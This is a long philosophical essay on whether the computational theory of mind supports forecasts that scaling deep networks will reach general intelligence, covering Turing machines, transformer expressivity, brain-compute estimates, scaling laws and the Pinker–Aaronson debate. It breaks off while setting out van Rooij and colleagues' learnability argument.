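# Does deep learning need the mind to be a computer? Computation, embodiment and the prospects for general intelligence

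## What is claimed when people say that thinking is computation?

The computational theory of mind is the view that thinking is literally computation and that, in people, the brain carries it out. The idea is older than electronic computers. Thomas Hobbes identified reasoning with adding and subtracting in the seventeenth century. *Computational Theory of Mind* (Colombo, 2026) describes the modern theory as the main paradigm in cognitive science today. Its critics hold that thought is a bodily, situated or living process that computation does not capture.

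People also use the theory to forecast what machines will do. Deep learning, the method behind systems such as ChatGPT, makes small, repeated corrections to the adjustable numbers in a many-layered network to fit data or increase rewards. Many people expect larger networks of this kind to match human intelligence in all areas. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever explained why he does in a 2025 speech in Toronto (The Decoder, *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever believes AI will shape everyone's life*). "The brain is a biological computer," he said, and he saw no reason why a digital computer could not do the same things. Whether that follows depends a good deal on what "computer" means.

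### What a computation is

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing reduced calculation to the minimum that a clerk with pencil and paper has to do. A Turing machine has a tape of cells, each blank or holding one symbol from a finite alphabet. A head sits over one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of a finite number of internal states. For each combination of state and symbol, a finite table of rules specifies what the head writes, where it moves and which state comes next.

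Colombo and Piccinini (2023), in *The Computational Theory of Mind*, illustrate this with a machine that turns every 0 into a 1 and every 1 into a 0. In a slightly adapted form it needs one working state, A, and three rules:

| State | Symbol under the head | Write | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | one cell right | A |
| A | 1 | 0 | one cell right | A |
| A | blank | nothing | none | halt |

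The tape starts with 011, and the head starts over the 0. The machine changes the 0 to 1 and steps right. It then changes each of the two 1s to 0, stepping right each time, until it reaches a blank and halts. The tape now holds 100. No step requires insight, and the table of rules would be the same for ink on paper or voltages in a chip. Computation, in the sense that matters here, is the transformation of states by rules that can be described without mentioning what the states are made of.

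This machine does one thing forever. Turing also showed how to write any machine's table as a string of symbols, and he designed a universal machine that reads such a string from its tape and then behaves exactly as the described machine would. A personal computer is in effect a universal machine with limited memory. He argued that whatever a person can work out by following an explicit recipe, some Turing machine can work out too. Alonzo Church proposed an equivalent claim at around the same time, using a very different formal system, and the two claims together are called the Church–Turing thesis. Turing also proved that no recipe can tell, for every formula of basic logic, whether it is a theorem.

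These definitions are mathematical, so applying them to a brain requires an account of when a physical system computes. The simplest account is that a system computes when one can pair its physical states with the states of some computation so that the transitions match. The philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1988 that, if any pairing is allowed, one can match the successive states of a rock to the steps of any computation that has no inputs or outputs. The brain computes by that standard, but so does a rock, so we learn nothing about minds from the theory.

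Philosophers have tried several ways to fix this problem. One is to require that, if the system had been in a different state, it would still have moved to the next state the computation prescribes. An arbitrary pairing with a rock fails this test because it covers only what the rock happened to do. Jerry Fodor, the theory's best-known defender, instead required the states to be representations, which are internal states that stand for something and can be accurate or mistaken about it. This excludes rocks, but someone then has to explain how a brain state comes to stand for anything.

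Piccinini himself proposes that a system computes if it has the function of transforming variables by a rule that is independent of the medium. An AND gate, for example, outputs "on" only when both inputs are "on". Engineers can build one from transistors or water valves, since all that matters is that each part has two distinguishable conditions. Many sorts of pump could do a heart's job, but they would have to pump blood. So hearts do not compute on this account, and brains do if what matters about nerve signals is something like their rate or timing, which other materials could reproduce. I think this is the most useful of the proposals for present purposes, because findings from brain research could count against the theory.

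### From nerve cells to a theory of mind

Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist, and Walter Pitts, a mathematician, were the first to connect Turing's machines to the brain. A typical nerve cell is "all-or-none": it either fires or stays silent. McCulloch and Pitts (1943) concluded in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* that propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not", could therefore describe the activity of nerve nets. If 1 stands for firing and 0 for silence, a cell that fires only when two others fire together computes AND, a cell that fires when either does computes OR, and a connection that suppresses firing supplies NOT. They conjectured that such nets could serve as the control unit of a Turing machine, and Stephen Kleene proved this in 1956. Their cells were heavily idealised, but John von Neumann used their method in 1945 to describe the design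 of a digital computer. A model of the brain thus influenced computer engineering before the computer had any influence on psychology.

Putnam brought the idea into philosophy in the 1960s. At the time, some philosophers thought that a mental state was a disposition to behave in a certain way, and others thought that it was a type of brain state. Putnam noticed that nobody identifies a Turing machine's internal state by its material. State A above is whatever state makes the machine respond to a 0 by writing a 1, and so on down the table. He proposed to treat mental states in the same way. On this view, pain is whatever state injury tends to cause and that tends to cause distress, avoidance and the wish for it to stop. This is functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does and not by what it is made of. It allows that a creature made of silicon could be in pain.

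Putnam's first version identified mental states with the machine's internal states, and in 1972 Ned Block and Fodor raised two objections to this. First, a machine has finitely many internal states, but the number of thoughts a person could have seems unlimited. Second, anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, and a bare list of states doesn't explain why.

In 1975, Fodor proposed that the brain stores and rearranges symbols in a "language of thought", much as a Turing machine does with the symbols on its tape. A thinker who has the symbols JOHN, LOVES and MARY, and the means to combine them, can form JOHN LOVES MARY, MARY LOVES JOHN and indefinitely many other sentences. The proposal also suggests how meaning could have effects in a physical world. A machine can apply a rule such as "from P AND Q, write P" using only the shapes of the symbols, yet the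 rule never leads from a truth to a falsehood. In this classical version of the theory, thinking consists of applying rules to language-like symbols.

The connectionist version replaces the symbols with activity spreading through a network of simple units. Each unit adds up the signals it receives, giving some more weight than others, and sends on a signal that depends on the total. Learning changes these weights. Information about any one thing is usually spread across many units, so there may be no part of the network one could label MARY. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* sets out a dilemma that Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn posed for connectionists in 1988. Either a network's representations combine as the parts of a sentence do, and the network is only a way of building a classical system, or they do not, and the network is a poor model of higher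 thought. Connectionists replied that human thought is less orderly than the dilemma assumes, or that the details of how a network implements symbols explain things that the symbols alone do not.

The classical and connectionist versions are less opposed than this suggests. A digital computer can run a network, and one can build a Turing-style machine out of a network, so the success of deep learning does not refute the classical theory. It also does not establish the connectionist theory as an account of how people think. The units in the best-known networks send out continuous values, whereas real neurons send discrete spikes, and *The Computational Theory of Mind* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the success of deep networks as models of the mind controversial.

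Both founders later retreated from this view. Putnam gave up the computational form of functionalism altogether, and by 2001 Fodor thought that computation explained mostly perception and similar peripheral processes, not general reasoning.

### A literal claim, and a more modest one than it sounds

Computationalists mean literally that the brain computes, just as the heart pumps, although their view is often called "the computer metaphor". Some dissenters use computational models of the brain but do not read them literally. Mazviita Chirimuuta, for example, treats the brain as like a computer in some respects and unlike one in others. That is a respectable view of the science, but it gives much weaker support to forecasts about machines than the literal claim does.

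On the literal reading, thinking is computation, so a machine that runs the right computation is thinking, not just simulating thought. A simulated storm, by contrast, gets no one wet. People feel strongly about this claim about machines, which John Searle tried to refute with his Chinese room argument.

The theory does not, however, say that the brain is a programmable PC. Colombo and Piccinini observe that if "computing system" meant laptops and phones, the theory would be false, and nobody could have stated it before 1945. Like most Turing machines, the bit-flipping machine computes without being programmable. A computationalist can deny that the brain has a central processor, stored programs, a memory separate from its processing, or digital signals, so the brain's lack of a hard drive does not count against the theory. Turing himself thought that the brain was not digital.

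Strong versions of the theory that thinking is computation include consciousness, while weaker ones cover perception, reasoning and the control of movement and leave open whether experience is computation too. Forecasting what machines will be able to do requires only a weaker version.

### How a deep network is trained

A deep network is a connectionist system with many layers. The strength of each connection is an adjustable number called a weight, and large models have many billions of weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that in a network for images, the early layers may come to detect edges and the deeper ones to combine edges into faces. These features emerge as training adjusts the weights, without anyone programming them in.

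A language model is trained on passages from real documents. Given a passage, the network assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, next "token", which may be only a piece of a word). The error is usually measured as minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the true next word. If the passage is "the capital of France is" and the network gives the true next word, "Paris", a probability of 0.2, the error is about 1.6. At a probability of 0.9, the error would be about 0.1.

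An algorithm called backpropagation then works back from the output layer towards the input and calculates how much a slight change in each weight would raise or lower the error. Each weight moves a small step in the direction that lowers it:

new weight = old weight − η × ∂E/∂w

Here E is the error, ∂E/∂w is the rate at which the error changes with that weight, and η is a small number that sets the step size. Developers repeat this adjustment over trillions of words. The code does not mention France, but a network that has learned some geography predicts better than one that has not.

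Predicting documents is different from solving problems, so developers then train the network by reward, which they call reinforcement learning. The network produces whole answers and receives a score for each. The score may come from a person, a second network fitted to people's preferences, or an automatic check such as running code to see whether it works. If the network attempts a mathematics problem eight times and gets it right twice, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its average score is 0.25. One common form of the method then adjusts the weights to make each right attempt more likely, in proportion to the 0.75 by which it beat the average, and each wrong attempt less likely, in proportion to the 0.25 by which it fell short. This method does not require example answers, but the network must sometimes produce a good answer itself, because eight failures out of eight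 would leave nothing to reinforce. This is one reason developers train it to predict text first.

Scaling means improving a network by increasing its size, its training data and the computing power it uses. For years that mostly meant bigger models and more text. According to the International AI Safety Report, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from further training after the initial training on text, and from extra computing when the model is used, which lets it work through intermediate steps before answering. Whether scaling has run out therefore depends on which kind of scaling is meant.

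### What would count as general intelligence

Mark Gubrud introduced the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on military technology. He meant systems that rival the brain in complexity and speed and can be used in almost any operation that would otherwise need a human mind. Shane Legg came up with the same phrase independently in 2001, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote.

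In the broad sense, general intelligence is competence across the range of tasks that people can do, including new tasks and physical ones. One test of this, from the psychologist Gary Marcus, is to work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. The narrower sense leaves out physical work. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) compares nine definitions and finds that most concern non-physical tasks. Its own definition uses the narrower sense but requires the ability to learn new skills. OpenAI's charter speaks of outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work", which seems to include physical work such as plumbing. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant this, because it closed its robotics division in 2021.

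They also concede that a system might need a body to acquire the knowledge that some non-physical tasks require. Leaving physical work out of the definition therefore does not settle whether embodiment is necessary to meet it.

Researchers disagree about how capable a system must be to count as generally intelligent. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the standard at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Morris and colleagues put "competent" general intelligence at the median of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. Burnell and colleagues propose testing systems on ten faculties, from perception to social cognition, and comparing the results with those of a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Iason Gabriel and Atoosa Kasirzadeh prefer five levels of generality to a yes-or-no classification. Majumdar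 (2026) goes further, arguing in *The Relativity of AGI* that "general" has no meaning until one states the tasks, how often each comes up and the resources allowed. A system can pass on one mix of tasks and fail on a slightly different one.

Whether current AI counts as generally intelligent depends a lot on the standard used. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) require breadth across domains and depth within them, but not perfection or a body, and conclude that current language models already qualify. Someone who also requires a system to handle physical tasks in a kitchen can accept all their evidence and still disagree.

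### The argument, and four positions on it

Sutskever's sentence compresses an argument that is easier to examine at full length:

1. Human intelligence is computation.
2. A digital machine can carry out any computation.
3. Training large networks will find the right computation.
4. So training large networks will reach general intelligence.

The second premise relies on the Church–Turing thesis, which concerns step-by-step procedures on discrete symbols. In the first premise, many computationalists use "computation" more broadly, to include analog computation, where quantities vary continuously as they do on a slide rule. If the brain computes in that way, the thesis does not directly apply to it. A digital machine can usually approximate a continuous process very closely, and that is probably enough, but this is an extra assumption.

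If the first two premises hold, they establish only that some program could in principle do what a human mind does. They leave open how much memory and time that program would need, and whether anyone would find it. Chess, for example, is finite, so a short program that searched every line of play to the end would play perfectly, but it would not finish before the stars burned out.

The rest of the argument depends on the third premise, which is about data, hardware and how a training procedure behaves. No theory of the human mind implies this premise. Nor does the universal approximation theorem, which concerns the functions a network could represent, not the ones training will reach.

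Because the forecast does not follow from the theory, one can accept or reject each separately. That makes four positions, though real people fit some of them only loosely:

- Thought is computation, and scaling will suffice. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, comes near to this, having suggested on CBMM's 2023 panel *Research on Intelligence in the Age of AI* that digital networks trained by backpropagation may be better than brains, though he was talking about how they learn and how easily one can copy them more than about size.
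- Thought is computation, but scaling will not suffice. This is roughly where Sutskever stands, since he calls the brain a computer and yet indicated in late 2024 that the earlier approach to scaling had reached its limits and that the field needed new ideas.
- Thought is not computation, but scaling will suffice anyway. Chen and colleagues are the nearest fit, because they argue, in Erika Johnson's account for UC San Diego, that intelligence does not have to follow the human model, so their case would survive the discovery that human thought is not computation (they do not themselves say that it isn't).
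- Thought is not computation, and scaling will not suffice. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus held, well before today's networks, that computing systems cannot have understanding, common sense or skilful behaviour.

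## If thinking is computation, will larger networks reach general intelligence?

Even if human thinking is computation that a digital machine could in principle carry out, deep learning will reach general intelligence only if a network of practical size can run the right program and training finds it. Mathematicians have proved a fair amount about which programs networks can run, but much less about which ones training finds.

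Some people reason in the opposite direction. Colombo notes that part of the support for the computational theory comes from the success of artificial systems at learning, reasoning and language. That success is legitimate evidence for the theory, but anyone who uses it this way can't then cite the theory as an independent reason to expect more success.

### The universal approximation theorem

In 1989 George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved that even very simple networks can imitate an enormous range of functions. In its modern form the theorem covers any continuous function g on a closed, bounded region of inputs. For any error ε above zero, however small, there is a network with one hidden layer,

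f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x + bₘ),

that stays within ε of g everywhere in the region. Here x is the list of inputs, the a's, w's and b's are adjustable numbers, and σ is the response curve of each unit, which can be any continuous function except a polynomial. The number of units, m, can be as large as necessary.

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, shows how this works with a single input. Each unit switches from 0 to 1 when the input passes a threshold (steep smooth curves do nearly the same job). To imitate x² between 0 and 1, a network can use thresholds at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. The first unit adds 0.01 to the output when x passes 0.1. The second adds 0.03 at 0.2, which brings the total to 0.04, the square of 0.2. Continuing this way produces a staircase that is never more than 0.19 from the true curve, and more steps would bring it closer.

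This network is a lookup table, and the table grows rapidly with the number of inputs. If the function changes no faster than its inputs and the permitted error is 0.1, one input needs about 10 cells, but a hundred inputs need about 10¹⁰⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Some functions need far smaller networks. Andrew Barron proved in the 1990s that, for functions without too much rapid oscillation, a network can avoid filling such a grid, and its average squared error falls in proportion to 1/k as the number of units k grows. The practical value of the theorem therefore depends on how much structure the function has, and nobody knows how much structure there is in "what an intelligent person would do next".

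The theorem also doesn't show how to find the network. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a critique of machine intelligence, accepts that the capacity to represent functions is not the bottleneck but argues that training on finite data may never reach the right weights. Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021) quantify the difficulty in *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning via Sampling Complexity bounds*. If we know only that some network approximates a function of d inputs well, any method that learns from examples needs on the order of ε⁻ᵈ examples to guarantee an error below ε at every possible input. For 20 inputs and an error of 0.1, that is about 10²⁰ examples.

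If a small average error is enough, the number of examples need not grow this fast, although the methods that achieve this might be too slow to use. The result also concerns the worst case, in which the learner knows nothing else about the function, whereas language and images have a great deal of further structure. (Iris van Rooij and colleagues went much further in 2024, claiming to prove that learning human-like thought from data is intractable.) I take Grohs and Voigtlaender's result to mean that a successful learner must have a suitable inductive bias, a built-in tendency to prefer some patterns over others that fit the same data. The universal approximation theorem does not establish whether today's networks have the right one.

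The theorem also concerns a fixed function with a fixed number of inputs. People can check a sum or follow an argument of almost any length, and they go on learning while they do it. Working out whether a network can handle problems of any length takes a different kind of mathematics.

### What a transformer can compute

Essentially all large language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, a step called attention scores how relevant every earlier token is to the current one, then uses the scores to take a weighted average of the information at those positions. A small network then processes the result at each position. A chip can do this for all positions at once, which makes transformers efficient to train. But a model with 50 layers processes its input in only 50 rounds, however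 long the input is.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, worked out how this limits what the network can compute. They assumed that the numbers inside the network have about log n bits of precision for an input of n tokens, which they consider realistic. They proved that one pass through the network can then solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates, plus "majority" gates that switch on when more than half of their inputs are on.

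Many problems with a simple step-by-step solution probably lie outside this class, TC⁰, including solving a system of linear equations and deciding whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets. This is uncertain because, as *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) points out, nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of all problems a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time. The limits also concern exact answers on sufficiently large inputs, so a transformer may do perfectly well on small ones.

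Merrill and Sabharwal suggested that this could be an inherent weakness of scaling. Training at a massive scale requires a design that computes mostly in parallel, and any design as parallel as the transformer would have similar limits. They also said the restriction might help by leaving fewer candidate solutions to search during training, though they had no evidence for this.

Researchers already had a way around the limit on a single pass. In a chain of thought, the model writes intermediate tokens and reads them back before it answers, so each token gives it another pass. This helps with tasks like the shell game, where a player has to keep track of the cups' arrangement after every shuffle. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on a version of this game with five objects and 60 possible arrangements. Networks that had learned to write down the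 arrangement after every shuffle were right at every length tested, from 8 shuffles to 128. When the researchers erased these notes just before the answer, accuracy fell to chance. Networks trained without notes managed only the shorter sequences.

He and colleagues also proved that, on a task like this one, no training method could produce a transformer that handles long inputs without the notes. They then ran the same test on open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. Erasing the chain of thought lowered these models' accuracy on competition mathematics by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling its sentences didn't reduce accuracy, but shuffling its tokens reduced it as much as erasing the whole chain. The mathematics results are weaker evidence than the shell game, because nobody knows how well a model could in principle do on those problems in a single pass.

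How much a chain of thought adds depends on its length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved most of the results below, under some technical assumptions about how attention works:

| Intermediate tokens for an input of length n | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Little or nothing more |
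| About n | Also anything a machine with finitely many states and no tape can do |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |
| No limit | Anything a Turing machine can compute |

The proofs show how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine by writing a record of each step: the state, the symbol written and the direction in which the head moved. To find the symbol now under the head, the transformer adds up all the past moves to get the head's position, finds the last time the head was there, and looks up what the machine wrote. So transformers, like digital computers, can carry out any computation, provided they can write for as long as they need to. In practice they can't, since memory is finite and, as Merrill and Sabharwal note, running a large model that many times would probably be impractical. People can't either, and Turing likewise assumed that his clerk had unlimited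 paper.

In these proofs, though, the mathematicians choose the weights. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) observes that much of the theory is about what transformers can express, and less of it is about what they can learn. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) do address learning in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*. They studied an idealised learner that sees worked examples up to some length and picks a simple transformer that fits all of them. With a fixed vocabulary and the standard ways of marking word order, this learner is guaranteed to extend its method to longer problems only if those problems lie in TC⁰. Under these conditions, the chain of thought loses its extra power when the network has to learn it from shorter examples.

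The trouble comes from copying long strings and from finding the latest of many entries about the same thing. Kraus and colleagues found a remedy for both, which is to let the network label every tape cell with its own "signpost" token and record changes of value instead of the values themselves. The idealised learner can then learn a method for simulating any Turing machine that works at every length. Small transformers behaved much as the theory predicts. They failed on longer instances of three tasks, including working out whether a nested formula of ANDs and ORs is true, and did better with signposts and records of changes. Real training is messier than the idealised kind, but this is some evidence that the format of a network's written working can matter as well as the network's size.

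### Computationalists who doubted networks

Some of the best-known sceptics about neural networks have firmly believed in the computational theory of mind. Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 dilemma for connectionists rests on what they called systematicity, the fact that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. A language of thought makes this unsurprising. One can design a network that represents both thoughts, but it is just as easy to design one that represents only the first. If minds were networks of that kind, they argued, it would be a coincidence that we never meet people who can think one thought but not the other.

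Some connectionists deny that thought is so systematic. Others, as Michael Rescorla reports in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argue that networks can be systematic without containing anything like a classical system. Either way, the argument is about which theory explains how people think, and it leaves open whether engineers could train a network to be systematic.

Gary Marcus is a computationalist who wrote a 2015 *New York Times* article headed "Face It, Your Brain Is a Computer", but he has argued since the 1990s that AI needs symbolic machinery alongside its networks. In that decade he trained a simple network to copy four-digit binary numbers, using only even numbers, which end in 0. When he gave it 1111, it answered 1110. Training had adjusted the connections to each output unit separately, and the unit for the last digit had never had to produce a 1. People shown the same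 examples usually guess that the rule is "repeat the input". Marcus concluded that minds have operations that apply to any value of a variable, and this is the kind of symbolic machinery he thinks AI needs.

In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested the point on a larger scale by training networks to translate commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. Networks that had seen other verbs in combinations, but "jump" only by itself, correctly translated about 1 per cent of commands such as "jump twice".

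Five years later, Lake and Baroni reported a very different result in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023). They invented a small language in which some words stood for coloured circles and others for operations, such as repeating a circle three times. Twenty-five people studied 14 examples and then responded to 10 new instructions, giving exactly the right answer 80.7 per cent of the time. Lake and Baroni also trained a standard transformer on a long series of such puzzles. The words changed meaning from one puzzle to the next, so the transformer had to work out the rules afresh each time to do well. It scored 82.4 per cent and made some of the same mistakes as people.

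A network with no built-in symbols can learn to combine words systematically, at least after training designed for that purpose. But this training method failed completely on established tests that required longer outputs or more complex sentences than those in the training examples.

Networks are still less reliable on longer problems. Kraus and colleagues cite several studies, some as recent as 2026, in which accuracy drops sharply as the number of reasoning steps grows. They also found that signposts and explicit records of changes helped ready-made language models with 7 to 70 billion weights, though these models are much weaker than the best systems of 2026. I think the evidence now counts against the strong claim that networks can't be systematic without built-in symbols. It gives more support to the worry that they are unreliable on problems longer than those in training.

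Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that a network which learns to handle symbols has merely implemented a classical system. This reply has some merit. C. R. Gallistel and Adam King argued in 2009 that animals need a memory in which they can store symbols and look them up in any combination. A scrub jay, for example, remembers what food it hid, where and when, and can use these records to work out which items have spoiled. Gallistel and King thought that the usual connectionist models of memory could not do this. A transformer that writes notes and looks them up through attention has a memory much closer to the one they described. But if that makes it a classical system, the classical theory gives no reason to doubt what deep learning can achieve.

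### Counting the brain's operations

Forecasters have also used the computational theory more directly, to estimate how powerful a machine would have to be. If the brain computes, one can ask how many operations it carries out per second and when machines will match it. Ray Kurzweil popularised this approach. New Savanna's *No one had predicted GPT-3. How do you update your priors?* (2022) reproduces a comment in which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls that it had struck him as "one of the stupidest theses I'd ever heard". He had thought that someone would still have to work out what to do with all those operations, and that this could take centuries. In the same comment, he admits that he utterly failed to predict deep learning.

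The most careful estimate is Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for the funder Open Philanthropy. One of his methods goes like this:

- The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between nerve cells.
- An average cell fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second, so between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second.
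- Imitating the effect of one signal might take between 1 and 100 arithmetic operations.
- Multiplying these gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second.

Carlsmith compared this with three other methods and concluded that 10¹⁵ operations per second is more likely than not to be enough, and that more than 10²¹ is unlikely to be necessary. He added that this assumes the right software, which might be very hard to create.

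Ajeya Cotra, then also at Open Philanthropy, used his work in a 2020 draft report to forecast when "transformative" AI would arrive, meaning AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. She estimated the total computation needed for training from several biological comparisons. The smallest was the computation a brain performs in its first 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, which at 10¹⁵ operations per second comes to 10²⁴ operations. The largest was the computation in all the nervous systems of our evolutionary ancestors, which she put at about 10⁴¹ operations. Most of the others combined the size of the brain with trends in how much data networks need. After weighting the estimates and projecting the price of computing, she gave even odds of transformative AI by about 2050.

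We can now check part of this. Nvidia's H100 chip, on sale since 2022 for tens of thousands of dollars, performs around 10¹⁵ operations per second, which matches Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. According to the research group Epoch AI, training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, about twenty times the 32-year figure, yet few people thought that GPT-4 was generally intelligent. The simplest version of the forecast, that human-level AI would arrive once a training run used as much computation as a human upbringing, therefore failed, though Cotra had given it little weight.

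Her overall date of 2050, however, looks too late. She assumed that better methods would halve the computing needed for a given result every two to three years, but Epoch AI later estimated that for language models it had halved about every eight months. In 2022 she changed her date from 2050 to about 2040, and progress since then has made 2050 look even more clearly too late.

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that the whole approach was unsound, because brains and machines use computation so differently that the amount one needs tells us little about the amount the other needs. The record partly supports him. The brain estimate can set a rough scale for hardware, but Cotra changed her forecast because of data on how fast machine learning was improving.

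### A case that needs no theory of mind

Researchers can collect that kind of data without any view about brains. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as developers increase the number of weights, the amount of text or the computing power. Each tenfold increase in computing power cut the error by about 11 per cent, as long as the model had enough weights and text.

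Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind refined this in 2022, after training more than 400 models. They fitted the error L to the number of weights N and the number of training tokens D:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The 1.69 is the error due to the unpredictability of text itself, which scaling cannot remove. The other two terms are the error added by having too small a model and too little text. DeepMind's model Gopher had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, for which the equation gives 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 1.99. The equation implied that Gopher was too large for the amount of text it was trained on. With a similar amount of computing, a model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens should reach 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. Hoffmann and colleagues trained that model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. Researchers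 at Epoch AI later refitted the equation and got rather different constants, but error still fell in the same general way.

Successful predictions are better evidence than an analogy with the brain, but the equation predicts only a model's error in predicting text. To conclude that larger networks will reach general intelligence, one has to assume that lower error will keep bringing new abilities and that the trend will continue far beyond the models measured. Zhao cautions that a scaling law may summarise what happens without fully explaining why, and without a full explanation it is hard to know where the trend will stop.

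The computer scientist Richard Sutton made a broader argument from history in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, he wrote, researchers kept trying to build human knowledge into their programs. This helped for a while, but methods that made better use of growing computing power, through search or learning, then overtook those programs. He advised researchers to stop building in their own ideas of how minds work. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that people had still designed the successful systems, including the networks behind the advances in vision, which are designed around the fact that an object stays the same when it moves across an image.

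Sutton's lesson favours learning at scale, but not language models in particular. Patel (2023) argued in *Will scaling work?* that powerful AI would probably arrive by 2040 or much sooner if language models kept improving with scale, and would take far longer if they did not. When Patel interviewed him in 2025, Sutton was sceptical of language models. He thought that systems which learn from their own experience would overtake models trained to imitate human text.

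This evidence would be the same even if the brain turned out not to be a computer. And if the curves flattened, a computationalist would have no reason to give up the theory.

### Pinker and Aaronson

Aaronson and the psychologist Steven Pinker argued publicly about scaling in the summer of 2022, when GPT-3 was the leading language model. Pinker has defended the computational theory of mind for decades, and Aaronson assumed it in the debate, so they disagreed about what follows from the theory.

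In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, Aaronson (2022) argues that if the computational theory is true, a computer could in principle simulate Albert Einstein's brain neuron by neuron. It could then run the simulation a thousand times faster, so that an Einstein who knew the physics of 1904 would discover special relativity within hours. Nearly everyone would call that superintelligent, so he concludes that superintelligence is possible and that whether we can build it is an engineering question. He says nobody knows the answer to that question, and he does not expect anyone to build superintelligence by copying brains. He also allows that someone could consistently accept his argument and think superintelligence is millennia away.

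Pinker distinguished between whether people think the way GPT-3 does and whether scaling up such models is the way to build better AI. On the first question, he pointed out that GPT-3 needed half a trillion words of training, equal to about 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children are fairly good at language after three years. On the second, he thought "general intelligence" was a meaningless goal. He defined intelligence as the use of information to attain a goal in an environment, so there are as many intelligences as goals and environments. He expected AI to bring "just better and better gadgets".

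He also doubted that speed would help the artificial Einstein much. The number of possible scientific theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so searching them a thousand times faster makes almost no difference, and experiments would still take just as long. Aaronson answered that the simulation, as a copy of Einstein, would already have his talent for finding shortcuts through the possible theories. That seems right to me, but it does not address the time experiments take.

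In the second round of their debate, *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* (Aaronson, 2022), Pinker compared superintelligence to Superman's powers. We can imagine them and would recognise them if we saw them, but that does not make them physically possible. Aaronson replied that this was a different objection from saying the idea made no sense. He then gave a reason to think that minds well beyond ours are possible: the width of the birth canal, the need to move about and a tight energy budget all limited the human brain, and evolution never selected it for algebraic number theory.

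I think Aaronson was right about what is possible in principle. Pinker's complaint about "general intelligence" is fair if the phrase means the power to solve any problem, but weaker if it means the ability to do the range of things that people do.

Pinker's practical judgements have held up less well. He observed that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write legal briefs, except to show how well it could fake them, but people now routinely use its successors for both. Aaronson had said that the rest of the decade would settle a good deal, and proposed watching, among other things, for whether language models could produce original mathematical proofs, which they now can. But Pinker's comparison with children concerns how people learn, so a machine that reaches the same abilities by reading thousands of times more than any person could is not a counterexample to it.

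## Is there a mathematical proof that machines cannot think as people do?

Pinker and Aaronson were arguing about what engineers were likely to achieve. A proof that machines cannot think as people do would end that debate, and critics of AI have offered two. A group of cognitive scientists accepts that thinking may be computation but claims to have proved that no machine could learn to think as people do from examples of human behaviour in a realistic amount of time. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose went further, claiming that mathematicians can recognise truths that no computer can reach, so thinking cannot be computation at all. Both arguments start from sound theorems, and the difficulty lies in applying those theorems to people.

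### Learning to behave like a person

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) assume for the sake of argument that human behaviour comes from a computational process, but they deny that engineers could recreate such a process by machine learning. They quote Fodor's remark, from a 2005 reply to Pinker, that "flying pigs are also possible in principle." They still regard computation as a useful tool for explaining the mind.

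Their proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to train a program to behave like a person. They call this problem AI-by-Learning, and it has the following ingredients:

- A situation s is a string of n ones and zeros that encodes everything relevant about someone's circumstances.
- A behaviour b is a string of m ones and zeros. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the smaller set that people might show in situation s.
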